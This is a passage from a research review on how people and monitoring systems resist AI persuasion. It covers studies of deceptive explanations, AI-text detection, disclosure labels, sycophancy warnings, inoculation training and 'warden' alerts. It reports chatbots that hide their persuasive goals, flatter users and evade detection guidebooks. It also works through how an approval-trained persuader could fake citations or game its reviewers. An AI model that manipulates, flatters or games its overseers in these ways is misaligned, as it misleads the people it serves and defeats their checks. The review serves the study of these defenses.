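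Logical validity did make a difference. An explanation is logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. People believed a false headline 0.35 points less when its explanation was invalid (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognize invalid arguments.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from only 28 headlines, the same comparison for true headlines gave a result that could be due to chance (p = 0.13), and nobody in the experiment received any teaching. One trivia item in the materials also wrongly treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. This error doesn't affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

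A bigger problem with using invalid reasoning as a warning sign is that a persuader can build a valid argument for any false conclusion if it is free to choose the premises. The insurance system might write, "Every policy more than two years old covers storm damage. This policy is three years old. So it covers storm damage." The argument is valid, but its first sentence is made up. Approval training already pushes in this direction, as the models Wen and colleagues trained made fewer of the reasoning errors that people look for.

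Training in logic still helps, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. A reviewer who rejects every invalid argument therefore forces the error into a premise, which she can look up if it is short and specific. If she never checks premises, her training stops helping as soon as the system learns to make valid arguments.

Most everyday arguments also leave some premises unstated. An answer can quote clause 12 accurately and leave out clause 31, which makes an exception to it. Every sentence in the answer is true, but the answer relies on the false, unstated premise that no other clause applies. The reviewer has to think of that premise before she can check it.

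### When a wrong answer looks professional

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested a persuader that can give its explanations any style. Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions, along with an AI's answer and explanation for each. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Llama 3.3, an openly available model, wrote the explanations, and the researchers varied the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout. They screened out the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, then asked participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

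In about 65% of cases, participants said that their rating rested mainly on the explanation. In those cases, wrong answers scored 4.53 and right answers 4.59, a difference that chance could explain. When participants said they had relied on what they already knew, wrong answers scored 4.47 and right ones 5.76. (People probably gave that reason most often when they did know something, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone could have switched to their own knowledge and done as well.)

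The most effective explanations for wrong answers cited sources and statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals did worse. A reader who watches for obvious manipulation would therefore be looking in the wrong place, and a reader who treats citations as a good sign would be worse off still. Trust also depended on the kind of question:

| | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
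|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

Fan and colleagues think that people can scrutinize an argument when the subject depends on reasoning, but defer to authoritative-looking facts when it doesn't. In medicine and business, participants trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. This fits the difficulty of detecting valid arguments from false premises, since a reader can follow the logic of a medical explanation without knowing whether its figures are real.

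The study measured trust, not acceptance, so it gives no miss rate. Most of the analysis treats the ratings as independent even though each person gave 40, so the small differences are less certain than they appear. Llama 3.3 wrote the explanations from fixed instructions, without feedback on which ones had worked.

### Readers who kept recognizing AI text

The studies so far make warning signs look fragile, but one experiment had the opposite result. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to read nonfiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Each AI article shared its headline with a human-written article from an American newspaper or magazine.

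Four of the nine rarely or never used AI for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles and mislabeled about half of the human-written articles as AI. The other five often used AI for writing and editing. Without training or feedback, they caught 93% of the AI articles in the first batch of 60 and mislabeled 3% of the human-written ones. Across five batches totaling 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong on one article.

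In the fifth batch, the AI articles were written to fool the experts. Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 to list the clues they used, and turned the lists into a guidebook covering things like vocabulary and tone. They gave the guidebook to o1-Pro, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, and told it to write articles that would fool a reader using the guidebook. The experts' majority verdict was right on all 60 articles.

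| Share of o1-Pro's articles caught | Before it had the guidebook | With the guidebook |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% | 90% |
| Expert 2 | 90% | 87% |
| Expert 3 | 17% | 0% |
| Expert 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 93% |
| Majority of the five | 97% | 100% |

Expert 3 shows how relying on warning signs can fail. This expert had caught 93% of GPT-4o's paraphrased articles, but took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used plenty of both. The other four experts were less confident, and Expert 1 wrongly accused 23% of the human writers in the last batch, up from 7%, though the majority vote accused none.

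Both defenses faced informed persuaders, but this one held while the detail test collapsed. One possible reason is the number of clues. The readers in Kleinberg and colleagues' experiment had a single cue, while the experts' explanations mentioned vocabulary, sentence structure, grammar, originality, quotations and more. When o1-Pro avoided the words on the list, vocabulary came up in 42% of the experts' correct explanations, down from 57%, and they still had other clues. Some fixes also left new traces. With the guidebook, o1-Pro used more varied names, often those of real people, but it added titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human journalists do.

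The experts may also have known more than they wrote down. Russell and colleagues gave the same guidebook to GPT-4o to use as a detector. It caught 80% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles but only 3% of those written with the guidebook, so the guidebook was almost no help once the writer had it too. But GPT-4o was a weak detector anyway. Without the guidebook, it caught 57% of the ordinary articles and 7% of the others. Several commercial and free detection programs also did much worse on the articles written with the guidebook. A likely reason, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), is that many such programs learn quirks of style in their own training data rather than stable marks of machine writing.

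Voting helped as well, because the experts looked at different things. If their errors on the last batch were independent, a majority of the five would catch about 97% of the articles even with Expert 3 catching none. If o1-Pro had also fooled Expert 4 every time, the figure would fall to about 73%, and if it had fooled a third expert every time, the figure would be zero. If all five experts had learned the same checklist, a persuader that defeated it would fool them all at once.

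### Could a persuader learn its way past the experts?

Nobody trained o1-Pro on the experts' verdicts, so the experiment shows only that the defense held against an informed persuader. We can still work out where such training would run into difficulty.

Suppose each wrong text carries five warning signs and a judge has an independent 50% chance of noticing each one. She accepts the text only if she misses all five, which happens about 3% of the time. With one sign removed, she accepts it about 6% of the time. Removing a sign doubles the acceptance rate however many others remain, so training still favors texts with fewer signs. But a thousand judged texts yield only about 30 acceptances, so the persuader may take a long time to learn which changes help.

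The experts' panel is a more extreme case. It accepted none of the 30 AI articles in the last batch, so a system rewarded only for majority acceptance would have learned nothing from that batch. A system rewarded for each vote to accept would have had 39 such votes to learn from, 30 of them from Expert 3. A company that wants a review panel to stay effective might do well to keep individual votes out of the reward.

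Cost would not stop a determined developer. Russell and colleagues paid each expert $2 per article, so verdicts from all five experts on 10,000 articles would cost about $100,000. The developer could then train a model to imitate the experts and train the persuader against it, at least until the model's verdicts stopped matching the experts'.

### Recognizing AI is not recognizing falsehood

Even a perfect detector of AI text would not help the insurance reviewer, because an AI wrote every answer she sees. Right and wrong answers both have the signs of AI writing, so rejecting answers with those signs would be general suspicion, and she would reject the right answers too. The signs help only where AI text is more likely to be false than human text. That may be the case for product reviews, where AI text may be more likely to be fake, but it is not the case for policy answers. Russell and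 colleagues did not study factual accuracy, partly because their experts rarely used it as a clue that a text was AI-written.

Another reason the experts' success may not carry over to detecting falsehoods is that they were telling two kinds of writer apart, and a writer's habits show up in almost every sentence. A system that writes both true and false answers has the same habits in both, so it doesn't have to imitate anyone to make a wrong answer sound like a right one.

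The models in that experiment are now old. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI text is still recognizable, using AI systems as the readers. On about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the company behind 98% of the texts written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. So newer AI writing still has recognizable features, and they differ enough between companies to tell their models apart.

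This is weak evidence about whether people can still see those marks. Most of the collection also pairs human documents with ones an AI wrote without trying to avoid detection, which is an easier test than an article written to get past a known list of clues. The comparison does help explain why GPT-4o failed with the guidebook. In a smaller sample that Desai and colleagues used to compare models over time, GPT-4o judged authorship of the prose with 55% accuracy and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%, so GPT-4o's failure was probably due at least partly to its own weakness at the task.

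### Signs that cost more to fake

A warning sign lasts if it is harder to remove from a wrong answer than from a right one. Likewise, a sign of truth lasts if it is harder to attach to a false claim than to a true one. Detail alone fails this test. In one made-up story, GPT-4-turbo moved a couple's log cabin to the shore of a lake "which shimmered under the moonlight," a detail that took no effort to add and that nobody could check.

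Details that someone could check can help expose liars even when the liars know that interviewers look for them. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an interviewing method based on these details, such as a named companion, a witness or a card payment. They cite research in which the method still worked after the researchers had explained it to both liars and truth-tellers. Truth-tellers could supply such details, but liars who did so risked being caught, even if they knew about the method.

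For the insurance system, the cost is lost reward. Suppose reviewers accept 30% of wrong answers that cite no clause. They accept 80% of wrong answers with a made-up citation, unless they open the policy, in which case they see that the clause doesn't support the answer and reject it. Let $p$ be the share of citations they open, and let the system earn 1 for each accepted answer and lose $k$ for each citation they find to be fake. Making up a citation stops paying when

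$$0.8\,(1-p) - kp < 0.3 \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{0.5}{0.8 + k}$$

If reviewers only reject the fakes they find ($k = 0$), they have to open more than 62% of citations to deter faking. If the penalty for a detected fake equals the reward for an accepted answer ($k = 1$), opening 28% is enough, and at four times that penalty, about 10%. A correct answer that cites the right clause loses nothing at any of these rates. Citations are easy to write, so the system is deterred from faking them only because reviewers sometimes open the policy.

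The numbers are based on the assumption that the reviewer recognizes a made-up citation as soon as she opens the clause. She would need longer to notice that a real clause only seems to support a wrong answer.

Demanding checkable details also hurts some honest people. A customer who was home alone when a pipe burst has no witness or receipt, so a reviewer who requires one or the other will reject his claim along with the fraudulent ones.

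## Warnings and training given in advance

The reviewer's checklist described what bad answers look like, whereas a warning tells the judge who or what is trying to persuade her, or what its aim may be. We might expect warnings to stay effective longer, because a system can rewrite its answers to get around a checklist but cannot change a warning that someone else has put at the top of the screen.

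### Recognizing an attempt to persuade

The case for warnings comes from research on advertising and attitude change. In Friestad and Wright's 1994 persuasion knowledge model, people respond to a message differently once they recognize it as an attempt to influence them. They often respond by *counterarguing*, or thinking of reasons the message might be wrong as they take it in. Wood and Quinn published two meta-analyses of experiments on advance warnings in 2003, and researchers who study AI persuasion cite that work to support the claim that recognizing persuasive intent makes people resist.

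A warning works only if it tells the judge something she didn't already know, that knowledge makes her look for objections, and she can find some. If she finds objections to everything, she will resist true claims along with false ones.

### Labels and disclosures of intent

In August 2026, a rule in the EU's AI Act began requiring chatbot providers to tell people they are talking to an AI. The week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested that kind of label in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. From the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, they took policies on which people's views had shifted a lot and the chatbot instructions that had persuaded best. The instructions told the chatbot to argue with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

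One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card labeled "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner during it. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions quoted on it, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label, and 6.3 with both the label and the instructions. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

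The label probably failed because it gave participants no new information. In every group, 98% to 99% knew they had talked with an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. But labels can also fail when they do give people new information. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policy. Some were told that an AI had written them, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the arguments moved all the groups about equally, by nearly 10 points. Knowing that an AI wrote an argument gives readers no particular reason to think it is wrong.

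Compared with participants who saw only the label, those who also read the instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative and reported more counterarguing, by 0.62 and 0.49 points on seven-point scales. They also felt colder toward the chatbot, though no angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, rather than cutting the conversation short. These results fit Friestad and Wright's account, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing only after they had measured attitudes, so they can't say whether counterarguing caused the smaller shift in attitudes.

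The card also combined several pieces of information, including that the campaign had told its chatbot to hide its purpose. That gives people a reason to distrust the campaign, whatever they think of persuasion in general. A campaign that was open about its aims would have a less damning card, and the experiment can't show how much effect that card would have had.

The server running the chatbot never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot could not adapt to them. This made the comparison clean, but it also meant the chatbot was still instructed to hide its goal from people who had just read those instructions. A persuader that knew what they had read could open by saying which side it was on, then raise the strongest objection itself and answer it before the person thought of a better one. Some people might respond well to the candor. I know of no test of this, so I can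 only guess how much of the 6.8-point reduction would remain.

Whoever runs the chatbot could also change the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a statement of purpose depends on what the deployer reports, and they recommend making such statements binding and open to audit. The deployer has a reason to be vague, because people who read the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported harsher penalties for it.

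### A general warning

A general warning about chatbots can be given without relying on the honesty of whoever deploys a particular one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave Americans a short paragraph saying that language models can sound confident and still be inaccurate, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may stress one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5, and some of them also learned which position the chatbot would try to persuade them toward.

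Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%. The general warning alone cut it by 46%. In the second experiment, the effect of the general warning alone fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and telling people the direction of persuasion made no detectable difference.

The "about half" figure is rough. The pooled reduction was 2.06 points, and people who saw no warning moved by a pooled 8.42 points, which would make the reduction about a quarter. This is only a crude check, because the two averages weight the experiments differently. The 8.42 points also include some movement that persuasion didn't cause. The chatbots mostly argued against each person's starting view, and people who first give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is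 still sound, because people were randomly assigned to see the warning or not.

An AI persuader that knows what readers have been warned about can adapt. If they are watching for one-sidedness, it can present both sides and make one slightly weaker. If they are wary of confidence, it can hedge. To the extent that a warning is a short list of such signs, it would stop working once persuaders learned to avoid them. The persuader can't remove readers' knowledge that someone may have instructed it to persuade them. But readers have that knowledge in every conversation, including those in which the AI is right, so they can't use it alone to decide when to distrust the AI.

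### When halving persuasion helps

Both experiments used contested political questions with no agreed right answer, so neither can show whether the warnings improved discernment. Orchinik and Rand measured general trust in generative AI before and after the conversation. The warning lowered it by 0.83 points out of 100, which chance could explain, and they take this as a sign that the protection was fairly specific. But someone can trust AI as much as before and still discount a true claim in the conversation she was warned about.

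Suppose a warning halves all persuasion, good and bad. Let a share $q$ of persuasive conversations move people toward views they would keep if they heard everything relevant, and let the rest move them away from such views, in both cases by $s$ points. The average movement in the right direction is

$$s\,q - s\,(1-q) = s\,(2q - 1)$$

and the warning halves it. That is an improvement only if the quantity is negative, which means only if more than half of the persuasion is bad. (If bad persuasion does more harm than good persuasion does good, the warning pays off even when somewhat less than half of it is bad.)

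A disclosure of intent could do better than this arithmetic suggests if it appears only when a campaign is behind the chatbot. It would then help people tell campaign chatbots from others, even if it didn't help them tell true claims from false ones within a conversation. The insurance reviewer gets no such benefit. A notice that the system is rewarded whenever she accepts its answer would apply equally to its right and wrong answers. Unless the notice makes her open the policy more often, it can only raise her threshold for accepting an answer.

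### Warnings about flattery

A chatbot can also influence people through *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users and endorse what they think or do even when they are wrong. A team led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky measured its effects in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, a single exchange with a flattering chatbot made people up to 28% less willing to apologize or settle a conflict. Telling them that the reply came from an AI made no difference.

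That result is about the same kind of label that failed in the political experiments. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that described the flattery itself. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified. In all but one group, a banner stayed above the chat throughout. One group was warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A second was also told that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. A third saw only a plain AI label, which had no detectable effect.

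The table gives the difference from people who saw no banner, in standard deviations.

| | Warned of flattery | Warned of flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they themselves were in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
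| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The effects in the first four rows are statistically significant and those in the last two are not, so Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot without reducing its influence. I think the data support a weaker claim. The effect on people's belief that they were in the right is only slightly smaller than some of the significant ones. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues decided that a warning had no meaningful benefit if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For the two warnings about flattery, only one of the four comparisons in the last two rows rules that out, so a small protective effect is still possible. Every group also talked with the flattering chatbot, so the experiment doesn't measure how much influence there was to remove.

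Ibrahim and colleagues cite research by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that flattering chatbots cause in political discussions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between an agreeable chatbot and users who update their beliefs perfectly rationally. The trade publication PPC Land reports that these users could still become confident in false beliefs, and that warning them did not solve the problem.

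A small calculation, much simpler than that simulation, gives one way this could happen. A woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her business idea is good. She assumes that an honest chatbot would endorse a good idea 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, so each endorsement multiplies her odds by 1.5. Now someone warns her that 70% of the chatbot's replies are flattery and endorse anything. Her calculation for each endorsement becomes

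$$\frac{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.6}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.88}{0.82} \approx 1.07$$

Suppose the chatbot in fact endorses the idea every time she brings it up.

| Endorsements | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her confidence without the warning | 50% | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Her confidence with the warning | 50% | 67% | 89% | 97% |

The warning makes the user's confidence grow much more slowly, which helps a great deal if she asks only ten times. But her confidence still grows, because she treats each endorsement as a little evidence. She would be safe if she took seriously the possibility that the chatbot *always* agrees, since fifty endorsements in a row would then be a reason to suspect flattery. A chatbot adapted to this defense could avoid her suspicion by occasionally disagreeing about something unimportant.

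### Why the results differ

One hypothesis is that people can argue against a chatbot that opposes them but not against one that agrees with them. A warned person has objections ready when a chatbot attacks her view, but when it tells her she was right to skip her sister's wedding, she would have to argue against herself. The results fit this hypothesis, since the chatbots that Orchinik and Rand used mostly opposed the participant's starting view, and the one that Ibrahim and colleagues used always took the participant's side.

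Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data give little support to the hypothesis that agreement switches off counterarguing. Their chatbot always argued for the policy, so it opposed some participants and agreed with others. Participants who initially opposed the policy counterargued more, as expected. But the disclosure's effect did not vary detectably with participants' initial views. If agreement switched off counterarguing, the disclosure should have had less effect on those who already liked the policy. This is only mild evidence against the hypothesis, because differences between subgroups are hard to detect and agreeing with someone's politics is not the same as telling them they behaved well.

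Perhaps warnings work when people already know the other side of the argument. Orchinik and Rand note that their topics typically have reasonably compelling arguments on both sides. Most people have heard a few of them, and a warning may be enough to bring them to mind. In a personal conflict, the missing argument is the other person's point of view. Cheng, Jurafsky and their team found that the flattering chatbot was less likely than a non-flattering one to mention the other person or their perspective. Warning users that the chatbot is biased doesn't tell them what that perspective is.

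*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) fits this explanation. The chatbot in that experiment was 28.7 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it favored the user's initial leaning, yet talking with it made people's choices less polarized. With a more flattering version of the chatbot, the gap grew to 58.7 points and the depolarizing effect disappeared. Apparently, even a biased adviser can move people away from their first reaction as long as it mentions enough of the other side.

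Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings didn't change. They also suggest that people may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. No experiment has yet varied both whether a chatbot agrees or disagrees with each person and whether a warning appears.

The insurance reviewer's risk depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is that the system agrees with her, she is fairly safe as long as it can't tell which way she is leaning. But if she can question it before deciding, it could learn to support whichever reading her questions suggest she favors. If the problem is that she lacks counterarguments, a warning will do little for her in any case, since few people already know objections to clause 12.

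### Inoculation

Training can try to supply the objections in advance. In 1961, William McGuire proposed that training could make people resistant to persuasion much as a vaccine makes them resistant to disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes how the method works. People first learn that a view they hold is open to attack (the threat), then meet a weakened version of the attack and work out how to answer it. McGuire found this more effective than giving people more reasons for the view, and Banas and Rains reached the same conclusion in a 2010 meta-analysis.

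More recent versions, often called *prebunking*, teach manipulation techniques instead of arguments about one topic. Komissarov describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos in ad slots. The videos covered techniques such as emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating, and cost about five cents per view. People who had watched them were better at identifying manipulative content. In the game *Bad News*, players write misinformation themselves.

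The finding most relevant to adaptive persuaders is what Banas and Rains call umbrella protection, in which people who have practiced answering some arguments also resist arguments the training never mentioned. If that held in general, a persuader would gain little from knowing which arguments the training covered.

But the untaught arguments in such tests are not the ones a persuader would choose. Suppose a course leaves out five techniques, and untrained people accept 60% of wrong answers argued for with any one of them. After the course, they accept 30%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 60%, depending on the technique. The average has dropped from 60% to 45%, but a persuader trained on these people's decisions would use the fifth technique more and more, and the course doesn't protect against that one at all. Protection against such a persuader therefore depends on the technique the course helps least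 with, and the average doesn't show how little it helps there.

McGuire's version of inoculation protects a view that someone already holds, whether or not it is true. A person who practices answering objections to a false belief will be harder to correct. The reviewer has no prior view about most claims, so she needs something closer to a skill. Komissarov makes the same point about teaching people to use AI, though he considers his own application of inoculation to AI untested. His evidence is informal observation from his courses, where students accept AI output uncritically, grow frustrated when it fails them, and end up trusting it for some tasks and not others.

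He thinks students must be fooled by an AI to become resistant, because being told about its mistakes isn't enough. The title of a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, reports that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce people's over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. A general habit of careful thinking also did not measurably protect the people Danry and colleagues misled.

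### Discernment or suspicion

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people better judges of news or only more suspicious of it. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed earlier studies of inoculation games with signal detection methods and concluded that the games made players more inclined to call news false without improving their ability to tell false news from true news. A later meta-analysis of 33 experiments, also based on signal detection, concluded that inoculation does improve this ability.

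Part of the difficulty is that many ways of scoring people reward suspicion, and the reward depends on how many of the test items are false. The warning in the signal detection table left the reviewer's discernment unchanged, but it changes her accuracy by an amount that depends on the test:

| Share of test items that are false | Correct before the warning | Correct after the warning |
|---|---|---|
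| 80% | 56% | 70% |
| 50% | 65% | 66% |
| 10% | 77% | 61% |

Someone who became more suspicious, but no better at telling true from false, would gain 14 points on a test made up mostly of false items and lose 16 in a setting where nine answers in ten are right.

The meta-analysis uses much more data than a reanalysis of a few game studies, and its methods are meant to separate the two effects, so I lean toward its conclusion. It doesn't settle what people have learned to discern, though. When researchers write false items that contain the techniques they taught, trained people can do well by spotting those techniques. This is real discernment on those items, but the gain in $d'$ will shrink if a persuader stops using the taught techniques, such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. Both sides of the dispute rely on messages that nobody had adapted to trained readers, so their evidence doesn't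 show how much of the gain would remain.

### Forgetting and adaptation

The protection from a course also fades as people forget it, even if the persuader stays the same. To the company, forgetting looks the same as adaptation by the persuader. If a course adds 0.60 to the reviewer's $d'$ in January but only 0.20 in July, she may have forgotten most of it, or the system may have learned to get around it.

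The company can tell whether she has forgotten the course or the system has changed by saving some of January's answers and mixing them into her work in July. If the course still adds about 0.55 on the old answers, the system has changed. If it adds 0.20 on both old and new answers, she has forgotten. A refresher restores what she has forgotten, but if the system has changed, it only makes her better at catching January's mistakes. The company would then have to build a new course from recent wrong answers, and that course would always be somewhat out of date.

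Warnings may become less effective as people get used to seeing them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect this to happen with their disclosure, but their participants saw it only once. An alert that appears when something specific goes wrong during the conversation might hold people's attention longer.

### Learning to be the model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the part of a language model instead of teaching them about persuasion. In a tutorial of about 15 minutes, participants went through three stages of training a chatbot. They predicted the next word, imitated example answers, then chose between two answers according to a reward model. They also wrote persuasive messages and saw how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

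Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money from them by any means and for no stated cause, and one helped them book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured." The payments were simulated, but participants were told to treat them as real.

The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% across the three scenarios (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%, p = 0.045). In the scam scenario, 32.4% of the control group paid. The same reduction in odds would bring that to about 22% for trained people. Trained people were persuaded less often in each scenario taken separately, but with about 46 people in each combination of scenario and training, those differences are only descriptive.

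The tutorial made people resist the charity as well as the scam. If the odds of saying yes fall by the same factor for good and bad requests, the gap between them in log-odds is unchanged, which is the pattern general suspicion would produce. Fan, Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build general resistance to both manipulative and legitimate persuasion.

The researchers also see signs of discernment. Among people who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity than the control group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the scammer ($43.18 against $60.82), though the tutorial also affected who agreed to pay, which complicates the comparison. Trained participants also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the control group did (6.17 against 5.31 on a seven-point scale).

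That last result worries me more than it encourages me. Fan, Ge and colleagues had ChatGPT label the chatbots' tactics, and it classified 23.2% of the hotel chatbot's sentences as biased information and 15% as scarcity, such as suggesting that rooms were running out. The chatbot was steering people toward chosen hotels, yet people who had just learned how models persuade found it more truthful and more persuasive. They may have been on guard for an open request and not thought of a booking assistant as making one.

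The tutorial's effect is also hard to explain. It raised participants' scores on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but those scores didn't predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. Because it isn't clear what protected people, it is difficult to say what a persuader would have to change to overcome that protection.

The participants' reasons for refusing offer some hints. One trained participant turned down the scammer because its replies were vague, and another because it kept repeating itself. An informed persuader could fix both faults with one line in its instructions. Like the hotel chatbot, it could also avoid asking for anything and present a short list with the option it favors at the top.

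## Alerts from a second system during the conversation

In the experiment by Fan, Ge and colleagues, even people who had just learned how models persuade found the hotel chatbot truthful. A second system could point out such a chatbot's steering as it happens. A *detector* checks each exchange for manipulation by the persuader, and if it detects any, an alert appears on the person's screen. The system cannot block or rewrite the persuader's messages, so the person still makes the decision.

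Each step can fail while the others work. Suppose the insurance company adds a detector that puts a note beside suspicious answers. If the detector misses a wrong answer, the reviewer gets no warning, and she may even take the missing note as a sign that the answer is fine. If it also marks many right answers, she will either reject them or stop reading the notes. If a note reads only "possible manipulation," she won't know where to look. She could also read a clear note and still accept the answer because her three minutes are up.

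### What the alerts changed

Three experiments from 2026 tested such alerts on people. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people talk through four decisions with a chatbot: whom to hire, how much access to give a coding assistant, which business strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the conversations, the chatbot (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. In the other two, it tried to help honestly. Some participants also had a "warden," the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the conversation and could send them private notes with a reason for concern and one suggested action.

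Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they picked from a short list. The chatbot secretly pursued a harmful objective, such as nudging someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. For 238 of them, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, explained how the tactic might work on the reader, and described the hidden incentive it might serve.

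In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a GPT-4o chatbot. At ten fixed points, the chatbot flattered them, favored a brand, claimed human experiences, slipped in a topic they hadn't raised, or encouraged something harmful. For some participants, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a classifier detected one of these patterns, and a message named the pattern and prompted them to reconsider.

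| | What the persuader achieved | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Hidden goal reached | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Smith and colleagues | Shift in belief, out of 100 points | 15.30 | 3.30 |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Steered recommendations followed | 71.7% | 53.7% |

The warden's effect ranged from 45 points in the investment scenario to 19 in the hiring scenario, and chance could explain the latter.

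Smith and colleagues report that the alerts reduced belief shift by 78%. They offered participants topics on which their own belief and confidence ratings had been lowest. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people rate again, so some of the movement in both groups probably wasn't caused by persuasion, as in the experiments by Orchinik and Rand. This doesn't affect the 12-point difference between the groups, but the percentage could be off. If ratings in each group would have moved two points without persuasion, the alerts removed about 90% of the persuader's effect.

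The third experiment had only 30 people in each group. In one of its choices, half of the people without alerts picked a hotel that the chatbot had praised, although it had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Among people with alerts, 13% did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected alerts to work best if people had to write a reply before they could continue. Compliance in that group was 63.0%, not detectably different from compliance in the group without alerts or the group that could dismiss them. A briefing before the conversation lowered compliance to about 60%, but the reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

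### The cost in honest conversations

Only Wachowiak and colleagues tested an honest chatbot. In honest conversations, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 points less often than people without one. General suspicion could produce this pattern if people nearly always followed honest advice to begin with, since high rates change little when the threshold shifts. But by the formulas for $d'$, people without a warden would have to have made the right choice over 98% of the time. If their rate was lower, the warden improved discernment.

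The warden also made listeners more suspicious in general. Wachowiak and colleagues ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model took the person's place. After statistical adjustment, the warden lowered the success rate of honest chatbots from 93.0% to 82.3% and of manipulative ones from 32.2% to 7.4%. That raises $d'$ from 1.94 to 2.37 and moves the threshold $c$ from −0.51 to +0.26. The effect is probably not the same size in people, because the simulated listeners followed the warden's advice against manipulative chatbots far more closely than the human participants did.

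Whether the warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If a share $m$ of conversations are manipulative, and a mistake costs the same in either kind, the warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes when

$$35.0\,m > 8.6\,(1-m) \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad m > 20\%$$

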